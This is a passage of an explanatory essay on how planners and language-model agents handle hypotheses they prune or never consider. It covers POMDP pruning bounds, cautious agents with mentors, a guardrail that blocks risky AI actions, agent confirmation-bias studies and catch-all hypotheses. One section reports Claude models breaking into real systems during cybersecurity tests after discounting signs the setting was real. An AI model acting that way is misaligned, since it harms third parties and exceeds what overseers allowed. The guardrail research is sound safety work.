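| Method | Reached first waypoint | Reached second | Reached third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on lost value | 100% | 100% | 90% |
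| Fixed number of hypotheses | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Probability threshold | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| No pruning | 100% | 30% | 20% |

The new rule's advantage over no pruning is unlikely to be due to chance, but its advantage over the other two pruning rules, nine successes against six, could easily be luck. The rule that keeps a fixed number of hypotheses did best when it kept only one, so with little time to plan, considering one hypothesis worked better than considering all of them. The guarantee was loose, since the new rule's best setting allowed an error of 20% of the maximum value.

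The bound averages over what might happen, so it offers less protection after a surprise. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that it saw the wall by the pit, and drops that hypothesis. It then sees something 200 times as likely beside the pit as in the corridor. A full calculation would now give the pit a probability of 67%, but the robot still gives it zero. This doesn't violate the theorem, because such an observation was very unlikely when the robot made its plan. But if the robot plans its next move from the pruned belief, a guarantee calculated from that belief won't cover the possibility that the robot is by the pit.

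### Leaving room for the futures nobody examined

Barenboim and Indelman avoid rescaling altogether. Their planner examines some of the possible futures and assumes that each of the others could turn out as well or as badly as possible. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1:

| Action | Probability of the futures examined | Their contribution to the value | Possible range of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
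| A | 95% | 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| B | 90% | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

Action A is better whatever happens in the futures the planner hasn't examined, so the planner can discard B and stop. If the ranges overlapped, it would have to examine more futures. The guarantee is certain rather than probable, and it holds however the planner chose which futures to examine. But the planner has to know the exact probabilities of the futures it examines, while POMCP needs only a simulator that produces examples. A planner that always explores the action whose value could be highest, and examines futures in the way Barenboim and Indelman specify, will find the optimal policy in a finite time, though that time may be very long.

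Other researchers get their upper and lower limits by solving an easier problem. In *Online POMDP Planning via Simplification*, Sztyglic and Indelman (2021) calculated the limits from a subset of the belief's particles and discarded an action only when its upper limit fell below another action's lower limit. In *Simplified POMDP Planning with an Alternative Observation Space and Formal Performance Guarantees*, Kong and Indelman (2024) simplified the observations instead, for example by assuming that the agent can see the true state at some steps.

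In *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees*, Kong and Indelman (April 2026) prove that the value of an action lies between two bounds that are easier to calculate. The lower bound assumes that the agent will ignore its observations at some future steps, which can't improve the best available plan. The upper bound assumes that the agent will see the true state at those steps. If the bounds for different actions overlap, the planner restores some of the real observations.

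In 100 simulations of a robot finding its way by beacons, this method took 20.7 seconds instead of 345.9 and earned almost the same total reward (12.50 against 12.64). A version based on POMCP needed 0.05 seconds to match what ordinary POMCP achieved in 2.5. The planner can also work out in advance whether its next action will be best after any of the most likely observations. If one of those observations arrives, it can act without planning again, which it did in 24% of the steps in another test. But both planners estimate the limits by sampling, so in practice the guarantee is not certain.

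Some agents need a guarantee about their worst outcomes rather than their average outcome. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) proves such guarantees for planners that use a simplified model of how beliefs change. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 100, omitting 1% of the probability can shift the overall average by up to one point, but it can shift the average of the worst 5% of outcomes by up to 20 points, because the omitted 1% could make up a fifth of those outcomes.

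All these guarantees compare a simplified calculation with a full one, so they don't cover errors in the full one. They assume that the agent starts with a complete list of states and correct probabilities for how states change and what the agent will observe. They also assume that rewards are bounded. If the robot has seen a third wall that isn't on its map, its model is misspecified, and even a planner that prunes nothing could drive into the pit.

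### Acting on the worst hypothesis that remains

The planners above try to stay close to the expected value of a full calculation. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is more cautious by design. It adds models of the world to a set, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It then scores each policy by its expected reward under the model in the set that is worst for that policy, and follows the policy with the highest score.

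The doctor's choice depends heavily on β. With β at 95%, she would keep indigestion and a strained muscle, which together have a probability of 98%, and drop the tear, so her caution would not protect the patient from it. With β at 99%, she would keep the tear and order the test. But with β at 99.9%, she would also test a patient with a 0.5% probability of a tear, even though sending him home has the higher expected value, because she ignores how probable a hypothesis is once it is in the set.

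Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a mentor, who can be a person or a policy that people already trust. It sometimes lets the mentor choose, mostly when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan. Their main safety theorem is about any event E that has never happened and that is simple enough for the agent's models to recognise. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

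1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior of the true model. The constant c is the prior of a pessimistic twin of the true model, divided by w. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever.

The agent's safety depends on keeping the twin, even though the twin is false. Since E has never happened, the twin has predicted everything as well as the true hypothesis has, and no evidence can lower its probability relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor, even if nobody has told it that E is bad or described E to it.

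The required β can be extremely high. If the true model has a prior of 1% and the twin is a tenth as probable, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.999%. With β at 95%, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model becomes more probable before the agent takes over.

This safety has a drawback, because the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent this cautious would probably never try a new treatment before its mentor did, however promising the treatment looked. The mentor gets fewer chances to try one over time, because the probability that the agent asks for help falls towards zero.

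Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent will do at least as well as its mentor, and it can do better. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But they give no limit on how long such learning takes, and the agent would need an impractical amount of computation unless its set of models was very simple.

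### Blocking actions that a plausible theory considers harmful

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) build on this work to design a guardrail, which blocks an AI system's action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' forecasts of harm could hide that member's warning, but the highest forecast can't be lower than the correct one. The difficulty is deciding which theories the committee should include.

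Their rule goes through the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. Take an action and three theories:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 1% | 100% |
| Second | 9% | 20% | 9.1% |
| Third | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The average risk is 3.7%. With α at 5%, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and puts the risk at 20%. With α at 0.4%, it keeps all three and puts the risk at 100%.

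Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk in the set will never be below the true risk. Here δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and the guarantee had to hold with 95% probability, α would have to be below 0.5%. The guardrail would therefore have to treat this action as certain to cause harm, even though it is almost safe according to the most probable theory.

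They also give a simpler rule for independent observations from an unchanging source. It multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory, then uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product. In this example, that is the second theory, which puts the risk at 20%. With enough data, the rule's estimate will be at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

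Both rules were tested in a simple game in which an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, learning from the rewards which paid best. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game, so the most profitable options were also the most dangerous. The agent began with 1,024 equally probable theories. To guarantee its estimates with 95% probability, it would have needed an α below about 0.005%.

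In 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail with a very low α blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler rule was about as restrictive as a low α. So the experiment supports the claim that keeping more theories prevents harm, but it doesn't show that the worst-case rule balances safety and reward better than averaging does.

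The amount of risk the guardrail permits also matters. An agent that accepts a 10% risk of dying on every turn would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 turns, even if it estimated that risk perfectly.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open problem, and suggest a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. Another problem is that the theorems require the true theory to be on the list from the start, and a complete theory of the world would be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues hope future guardrails can use partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, which might remove the need for any single theory to be entirely correct.

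## Do language-model agents consider enough alternatives?

A planning program that prunes its hypotheses stores a probability for each one, so its designers can limit how much it leaves out. A language-model agent, a language model that can take actions such as searching documents or running code, usually has no list of probabilities and holds its hypotheses as text. An agent repairing a website might write that the database is probably down and start checking it, without naming any other cause or giving this one a numerical probability.

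Nobody can calculate the omitted probability for a language-model agent. If its notes never mention a faulty network, it may not have thought of one, or it may have dismissed the idea without writing it down. Researchers therefore mostly study the agents' actions, such as which tests they run and which documents they open. Some designers add an explicit list of hypotheses.

### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each followed it, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

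Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tests 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. Both follow the rule, as does every other set that fits the guess, so such tests can never show that the guess is too narrow. Testing 1-2-3 would show it at once, because 1-2-3 follows the rule but doesn't fit the guess.

Six of the 29 people were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 found it eventually. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those six ran an average of 1.79 tests that broke their current guess for every test that fitted it, while the rest averaged 0.24. Psychologists call the tendency to seek support for one's existing beliefs confirmation bias.

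Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to eleven language models, counting three Qwen models twice, with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning. Each game lasted 45 turns, and in every turn the model stated its current guess at the hidden rule and tested a set of three numbers. The researchers used a standard prompt and two others that psychologists had developed for people. Under "Think in opposites", the model had to pick a property of its last test and reverse it. Under "Dual goal", it had to find two rules, one for the sets that follow the hidden rule and one for those that don't.

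Success ranged from 6% to 78% across the models and prompts. Averaging the published results gives this:

| Prompt | Six models that wrote out their reasoning | Five that did not | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% | 32% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% | 41% |
| Dual goal | 57% | 13% | 37% |

Jhaveri and colleagues' main result is that prompting models to consider counterexamples raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those averages cover only the six models that wrote out their reasoning. Across all eleven models, average success rose from 32% to 39%, and the dual-goal prompt made some of the other five perform worse.

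Models that ran more tests against their own guesses tended to find more rules. But having the largest Qwen model write out its reasoning raised its success from 33% to 41%, even though it then ran only 0.14 tests against its guess for every test that fitted it, down from 0.50. So the number of tests against a guess is an incomplete measure of how well an agent explores.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect

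Jhaveri and colleagues began each game with numbers that fitted four different rules. One of their examples is −9, 55, −71. All three numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of 3. Suppose that these four rules are equally likely and the agent's guess is "all odd". It could run any of these tests:

| Test | All odd | Middle largest | Mixed signs | Multiple of 3 | What the answer reveals |
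|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 9, −5 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Nothing |
| 1, 5, 7 | Fits | No | No | No | Whether the rule is "all odd" |
| 1, 7, 5 | Fits | Fits | No | No | Which half of the list contains the rule |

These are all positive tests, meaning the agent expects a "yes" if its guess is right. One is useless and another is as good as any test could be, but an agent considering only "all odd" can't tell which is which.

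Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, show that positive tests can nevertheless be close to the best choice for someone who has only a few of the hypotheses in mind. Suppose that N hypotheses are equally likely, and that a test case fits y of them and does not fit the other n. After the answer, the expected uncertainty, in bits, is

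(y × log₂ y + n × log₂ n) / N

A yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit, and the formula gives its lowest value when y and n are equal. With 32 hypotheses, the uncertainty starts at 5 bits, so a learner needs at least five answers.

If each of the 32 hypotheses fits only 10% of the possible cases, a case chosen at random will fit about three of them, and the answer will provide 0.45 bits of information. If the learner has four hypotheses in mind and picks a case that fits all four, it will probably also fit about three of the other 28, for a total of seven, and the answer will provide 0.76 bits. This positive test is better because the answer to a random test is usually an uninformative "no".

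This defence of positive testing works only if hypotheses typically fit fewer than half of the possible cases. Two of the four rules in the table fit more than half, since about 75% of random sets have mixed signs and about 70% contain a multiple of 3. Navarro and Perfors' simplest version also assumes that whether one hypothesis fits a case is unrelated to whether another does. This isn't true in the 2-4-6 task, where any triple that fits "even numbers that go up by two" also fits "even numbers in increasing order" and "numbers in increasing order".

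A standing instruction to look for counterexamples is therefore not always right. In Navarro and Perfors' analysis, a learner should start with positive tests and move away from them as it eliminates hypotheses and has more of the remaining ones in mind. For example, a doctor who suspects a tear in the aorta does well to order the scan that would reveal one, because few other diseases would produce the same image.

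### Training an agent to look for counterexamples

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen models to propose, without the "think in opposites" prompt, the kinds of tests the models had proposed with it. The trained models found more rules. They also did better at a different task, working out which objects switched on a machine, though prompting them directly helped more.

The models then tried competition mathematics problems, with up to five further attempts after each wrong answer. The smaller model eventually solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% without the training. The larger model's gain, from 73% to 80%, could have been due to chance.

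All the models in this study are now old. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already found 73% of the rules with the standard prompt, so current models may need much less help with a game like this. Real investigations also seldom provide a quick, truthful answer to every test.

### Settling on an answer early

An agent may start with several possibilities and drop all but one too soon. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside a model. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required document searches. At the fourth step, they compared the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing text, across the ten runs. On questions where these states were more alike, the runs later varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35).

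This could simply be because the runs had found the same documents. Similarity between the documents better predicted how much the runs varied (−0.63), and the internal states no longer predicted it once Mehta and Datta accounted for the documents' full text. The states were also about as similar for questions the agent consistently got wrong as for those it got right. So the measure can show that an agent's runs have settled, but not whether they settled too early or on a wrong answer.

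Ten runs of the agent seem to have disagreed little about the answer here, although repeating runs is an obvious way to get more hypotheses. All ten were correct on 64 questions and all ten were wrong on 23. The agent may have answered some of the 23 correctly but in an unexpected form, since the same model scored 92% in a later experiment with more lenient marking. In that experiment, the agent's runs varied 28% less when it was told to commit to a strategy than when it was given a filler instruction of the same length, but its answers were no more accurate.

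Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of early commitment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*. A model had to pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the model could learn this only from their results. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model often picked a helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in some runs they picked the worse one.

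An agent that tries both helpers each round until only one succeeds, and then always uses that one, will settle on the worse helper 40% of the time. A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to the less-tested option avoided this problem. In a more complicated version with several agents, telling the models to balance trying new helpers against using good ones often worked worse than choosing helpers at random.

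### Starting from a wrong suggestion

A user often gives an agent its first hypothesis. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (November 2026) tested what happens when that hypothesis is wrong. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. In one collection, early first-hand records named the true author of a work, and later records named someone else. The agent had to find the author using up to eight searches and document openings. In some trials, the user suggested the wrong person, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check.

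An agent can fail to correct the user because its searches don't return the evidence for the right answer, because it doesn't open that evidence, or because it opens the evidence and still gives the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu recorded each stage in about 200 collections per model. The middle three columns show how many percentage points each figure fell when the user made the wrong suggestion:

| Model | Correct answers | Searches found the evidence | Agent opened the evidence | Gave the suggested answer after opening it |
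|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often did not open it. The last three models opened it almost as often as before but were still less accurate. The suggestion did not detectably harm three other Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so not all current models have this weakness.

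The GPT models may not have been avoiding contrary evidence. When given the wrong suggestion, Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, up from 14%. The search tool matched keywords, so it returned documents containing that name. An agent could also reasonably give some weight to a user's hunch. When Xiao and Yu asked the agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed much less and in no consistent direction, which suggests that having a hypothesis is not in itself a problem.

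Telling the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30 points for Luna, 40 for Sol and 23 for Qwen3-Next. GLM-5 also gained 30 points, although it opened hardly any more of the evidence. MiniMax opened more of the evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate. Making an agent look at an alternative therefore doesn't guarantee that it will judge the alternative well.

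Earlier work can also keep an agent on an unproductive line of search. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten earlier steps that had made no progress. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after ten irrelevant steps and 100% with no record. Seven other models also switched less often, but by at most 17 percentage points.

### Evidence that a simulation was real

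*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems while taking cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

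This kind of mistake is easy to make because a good simulation looks real. Suppose an agent is 99% sure it is in a simulation and then notices a detail that is twice as likely in a real system. Its confidence should fall only to 98%. But breaking into a real company's system could do so much harm that the agent should still stop and ask, just as the doctor should test for a tear that her patient probably doesn't have.

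### Making the agent list what could be wrong

An agent can check an action carefully and still miss a fact that makes it wrong. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list but misses a message in which one guest cancelled.

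Their system, BlackSwan, makes the agent look for such facts before it changes anything:

1. The agent predicts what the action will achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, each linked to a part of the code it is about to run.
3. It tests every item on the list using what it has already seen or new actions that only read information.
4. If the evidence confirms any item, the agent drops the action and drafts another. Otherwise it goes ahead.

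The agent has to finish the list before it starts testing. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that listed and tested concerns at the same time tended to raise only those they predicted would be easy to settle.

In tests on simulated phone and web apps, where an agent has to carry out a user's requests, BlackSwan succeeded on 84.7% of the 417 hardest tasks. The best alternative, which looks for evidence that an action is right, succeeded on 69.8%. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, BlackSwan still succeeded on 81.5% and the best alternative on 56.3%. These gains are large, but BlackSwan also organises its checks differently from the other methods, so its search for counter-evidence may not account for all of them.

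The list doesn't include how likely each concern is or how much harm it could cause. If the agent can't confirm or rule out a concern, BlackSwan lets the action go ahead. This makes sense for a possible network error, but it could be disastrous if the concern is that the action will delete a user's only copy of a file. The same model writes the plan and the list, so the list can't include a danger the model has never thought of.

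Another design, EvoBelief (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), keeps hypotheses from one task to the next. It stores each one in the form "under condition C, action A has result Y". If a chemical unexpectedly breaks down, for example, the agent can keep the temperature, the heating time and the container as separate hypotheses about the cause until an experiment distinguishes them. A hypothesis can guide later plans only after it has passed enough independent tests.

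In a set of simulated household tasks, EvoBelief succeeded 66.4% of the time with one model and 76.1% with another, compared with 42.5% and 44.8% for a version that could not use what it had learned. Requiring tests protects the agent from acting on bad guesses, but it also prevents untested hypotheses about danger from affecting its plans. An agent that suspects a mixture will explode needs to take that risk into account before repeated tests confirm it.

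An agent can also improve an explanation by revising it. In *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for a description matching a given group of items in a database, such as what three basketball players have in common. The system proposes a description, looks up which items fit it, and works out which part of the description is wrong. It then revises the description for up to three rounds, using its earlier attempts, and keeps the best one. This gave better matches than producing a single description. Revision is easier for this system than for a doctor because the system can use the database to calculate how well each description fits the given items.

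### A panel of simulated doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system in which one language model plays five members of a medical panel. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. The other three choose tests, control spending and check for errors.

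The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the system started with a short summary and had to ask for all other information. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. A model working without the panel settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered poisoning in the first round, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

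A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the system was right in 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches and 22% for physicians who could not. The gap between the two groups of physicians suggests that they missed some diagnoses they could recognise because they had not thought of them, a familiar problem in human diagnosis. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, whereas specialists would normally handle the hardest cases.

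According to the study's data, summarised in IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), much of this success came from better underlying models, and the panel added to it. The 2025 results show the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 was right 78.6% of the time on its own and 81.9% with the panel. That difference was not statistically significant, but the panel cut spending on tests by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points.

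These comparisons don't show how much the list of diagnoses helped. Nori and colleagues compared the whole panel with a model that had no panel, and every version of MAI-DxO they tested kept the same basic structure. The improvement could have come from the list, Dr. Challenger or the more careful choice of tests.

A list of the three most likely diagnoses can also leave out the one that matters most. The man with chest pain had a 2% chance of a tear, which was enough to justify a test. If anxiety had been a fourth possibility, with a 5% chance, it would have pushed the tear off the list. Dr. Challenger might have brought the tear back. However, none of the patients in the difficult cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who only had indigestion.

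## How should an agent allow for hypotheses it has not thought of?

When a doctor leaves a diagnosis off a list of three, it is at least one that doctors know. The physician who trained before anyone had described tears of the aorta was worse off because she had never learned of that diagnosis, and scientists may often be in her position.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, only for later generations to come up with a better one. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, never weighed special relativity because none of them had thought of it. Stanford calls such theories unconceived alternatives, and infers that today's best theories probably have some too.

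The main reply is that past science is a poor guide to present science. There are far more scientists now, with better instruments, and they have already ruled out many alternatives, so a theory that survives today has passed a harder test. This is fair for well-explored subjects. But scientists' sense that little is missing is weak evidence, because people tend to think they have nearly exhausted the possibilities when they haven't, as the students did with the parking problem. Stanford's argument is also stronger in some subjects than in others. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, points out that the history of physics may be a reason to doubt current theories of matter but has little bearing on whether syphilis came to Europe from the Americas.

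### A place for "something else"

Someone who accepts Stanford's argument learns only that the list of hypotheses is probably incomplete. The simplest way to allow for this is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true.

If an agent reserves no probability for hypotheses it has not thought of, the probabilities of its existing hypotheses already sum to 1. Any new hypothesis therefore gets a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so no evidence can then raise the hypothesis's probability above zero.

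*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen follows the hygiene rules and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for a clean kitchen and one in 3,125 for a dirty one, so if she began with even odds, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. She then realises for the first time that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

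Suppose she had started with a catch-all, giving 45% to each kind of kitchen and 10% to "something else". To update these figures, she needs the probability of five positive tests if "something else" is true:

| Chance of five positives if "something else" is true | Posterior of "something else" |
|---|---|
| Certain | 99.9% |
| 1 in 32 | 95.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.5% |

Contaminated strips belong in the first row, and strips that gave random results, like coin tosses, belong in the second. The catch-all's main defect is that she has no good reason to pick any row until she has thought of a particular alternative.

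This defect doesn't affect every hypothesis. Romanovskiy mentions the hypothesis that a woman is pregnant, where "something else" just means that she isn't. The test's false positive rate then gives the missing number, which is the probability of a positive result if she isn't pregnant. No one has a comparable rate for the unknown rivals of a theory of physics.

Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the prior of the catch-all and the probability of the evidence under it as unknowns. The inspector can still work out that a dirty kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one, because the unknowns cancel. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it a prior as if she had considered it from the start, and applies the evidence she already has. If contaminated strips and a dirty kitchen have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times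 as probable as a dirty kitchen.

This is enough to rank the hypotheses on her list. But to calculate the expected value of closing the restaurant, she needs the probabilities themselves, so she has to put some number on "something else".

Another weakness of the method, as *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows, is that an agent using it loses the usual guarantee of ending up with the true hypothesis. The agent may be misled by an endless supply of false hypotheses that fit past evidence too well, such as the claim that a coin was bound to produce exactly the 100 tosses just seen. One repair is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old evidence no better than the agent did. The inspector's five positive tests would then not count in favor of contamination, and she would have to collect new evidence. That seems too strict for an idea as ordinary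 as a bad batch of strips, though testing a dish she knows to be clean would soon show whether the strips are bad.

### Should every list include a catch-all?

An argument by the philosopher Michael Strevens seems to support always including a catch-all hypothesis, which covers the theories the agent has not thought of. If the probabilities of the known theories sum to 1, the agent should be willing to bet everything it owns that no new theory will turn up, even if it would gain nothing by winning. Romanovskiy replies that offering someone this bet makes them think of the possibility of a new theory. The argument therefore shows only that people should include a catch-all once somebody has raised that possibility.

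Romanovskiy's reply is right about explicit bets, but many ordinary actions are implicit bets of the same kind. A doctor who sends a patient home because every cause on her list is harmless is betting the patient's life that the true cause is on the list.

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard Bayesian theory already requires a catch-all, because an agent with a probability for a statement must also have one for its negation. Someone who has been given a wrapped book, and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, must therefore have a probability for "neither". De Canson also denies that this probability is especially hard to judge. If the giver loves experimental writing, "neither" may be the best bet. And a person with no training in physics is as unable to assess supersymmetry as to assess theories that nobody has proposed. These examples show that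 a catch-all can have a reasonable prior. They are less help with the inspector's problem, which was to say what "something else" predicts.

John Earman objected in 1992 that if every new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, later theories will get less and less. If the catch-all starts at 20% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth will start at 0.02%. Earman also pointed out that a scientific revolution should make the old theories less probable, but taking probability from the catch-all leaves theirs unchanged. Wenmackers and Romeijn can answer both objections because they revise the priors each time a theory is added and then apply the old evidence again.

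Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, raise a more basic doubt about whether an agent can understand "everything else" as a hypothesis. Doing so would seem to require some grasp of all the possibilities, which the agent lacks. They accept that an agent may use a catch-all but don't think rationality requires it.

The case for including a catch-all seems stronger for an agent that has to act. The probability the agent gives the catch-all is its estimate of δ, so it indicates how far off the agent's expected values could be. An agent without a catch-all acts as if δ were zero.

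### Keeping the old ratios

The change that occurs when an agent conceives of a possibility for the first time is called awareness growth. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it in 2013, which they named reverse Bayesianism. The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a version of it, as do Wenmackers and Romeijn. If A and B are two hypotheses that the agent already had, and that cannot both be true, then

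P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P is the agent's probability before its awareness grows and P⁺ is its probability afterwards.

Suppose the physician who has never heard of aortic tears gives indigestion a probability of 0.60 and a strained muscle 0.40. After a colleague tells her about aortic tears, she gives them a probability of 0.25. That leaves 0.75 for the other two hypotheses, so she multiplies each of their old probabilities by 0.75, which gives 0.45 and 0.30. Indigestion is still one and a half times as probable as a strained muscle.

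The name fits because this is Bayes' rule run backwards. If a scan later rules out a tear, she divides the other two probabilities by 0.75 and gets back to 0.60 and 0.40. The rule seems reasonable, since hearing that arteries can tear is no evidence about whether indigestion or a strained muscle is more likely.

But nothing in the rule fixes the 0.25. All these answers obey it:

| Tear | Indigestion | Strained muscle | Better action |
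|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.594 | 0.396 | Send home |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | Test |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Test |

The last column uses the earlier threshold of 1/91. The physician's choice depends entirely on the number that the rule leaves open.

### When the ratios should change

Sometimes a new possibility changes how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. The person becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend then suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. The person had never thought of this, and an affair now seems much less likely compared with a friendship.

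Suppose the person first gave an affair a probability of 5% and friendship 95%. They thought a secret visit had a 40% chance during an affair but only a 0.5% chance between friends, so after seeing the visit, they raised the probability of an affair to 81%. Then they think of a party, which would give friends a good reason to be secretive. If this raises the chance of a secret visit between friends to 5%, the probability of an affair drops to 30%. The odds of an affair have gone from about four to one in favour to more than two to one against. This breaks the rule, yet the person seems to be thinking more sensibly than before.

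A defender of the rule could say that the person first becomes aware of the party, keeping the odds at four to one, and then revises the odds in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson reject this division as artificial because nothing happens between the two steps to justify the revision.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, has a different kind of counterexample. Someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The onlooker therefore gives heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 50% each, since tails and "lion" seem to come to the same thing. The onlooker then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If Stonehenge gets 10%, there are two ways to keep an old ratio:

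| | Heads | Lion | Stonehenge | Tails in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | – | 50% |
| Keep heads equal to lion | 45% | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| Keep heads equal to tails | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Keeping both ratios would force the probability of Stonehenge to zero. The last row is clearly right, because a new picture on one side of a fair coin can't make that side more likely to land face up.

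Keeping the ratios between the broader categories seems right for the coin but wrong for a second case that Mahtani pairs with it. A guest hears singing in the shower of a flat. The guest knows of two people who live there, the landlord and a tenant called Bob, and thinks each is equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. It seems right to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let the total probability for "a tenant" rise above 50%. The two cases have the same structure and the same starting probabilities but opposite answers, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can get both right.

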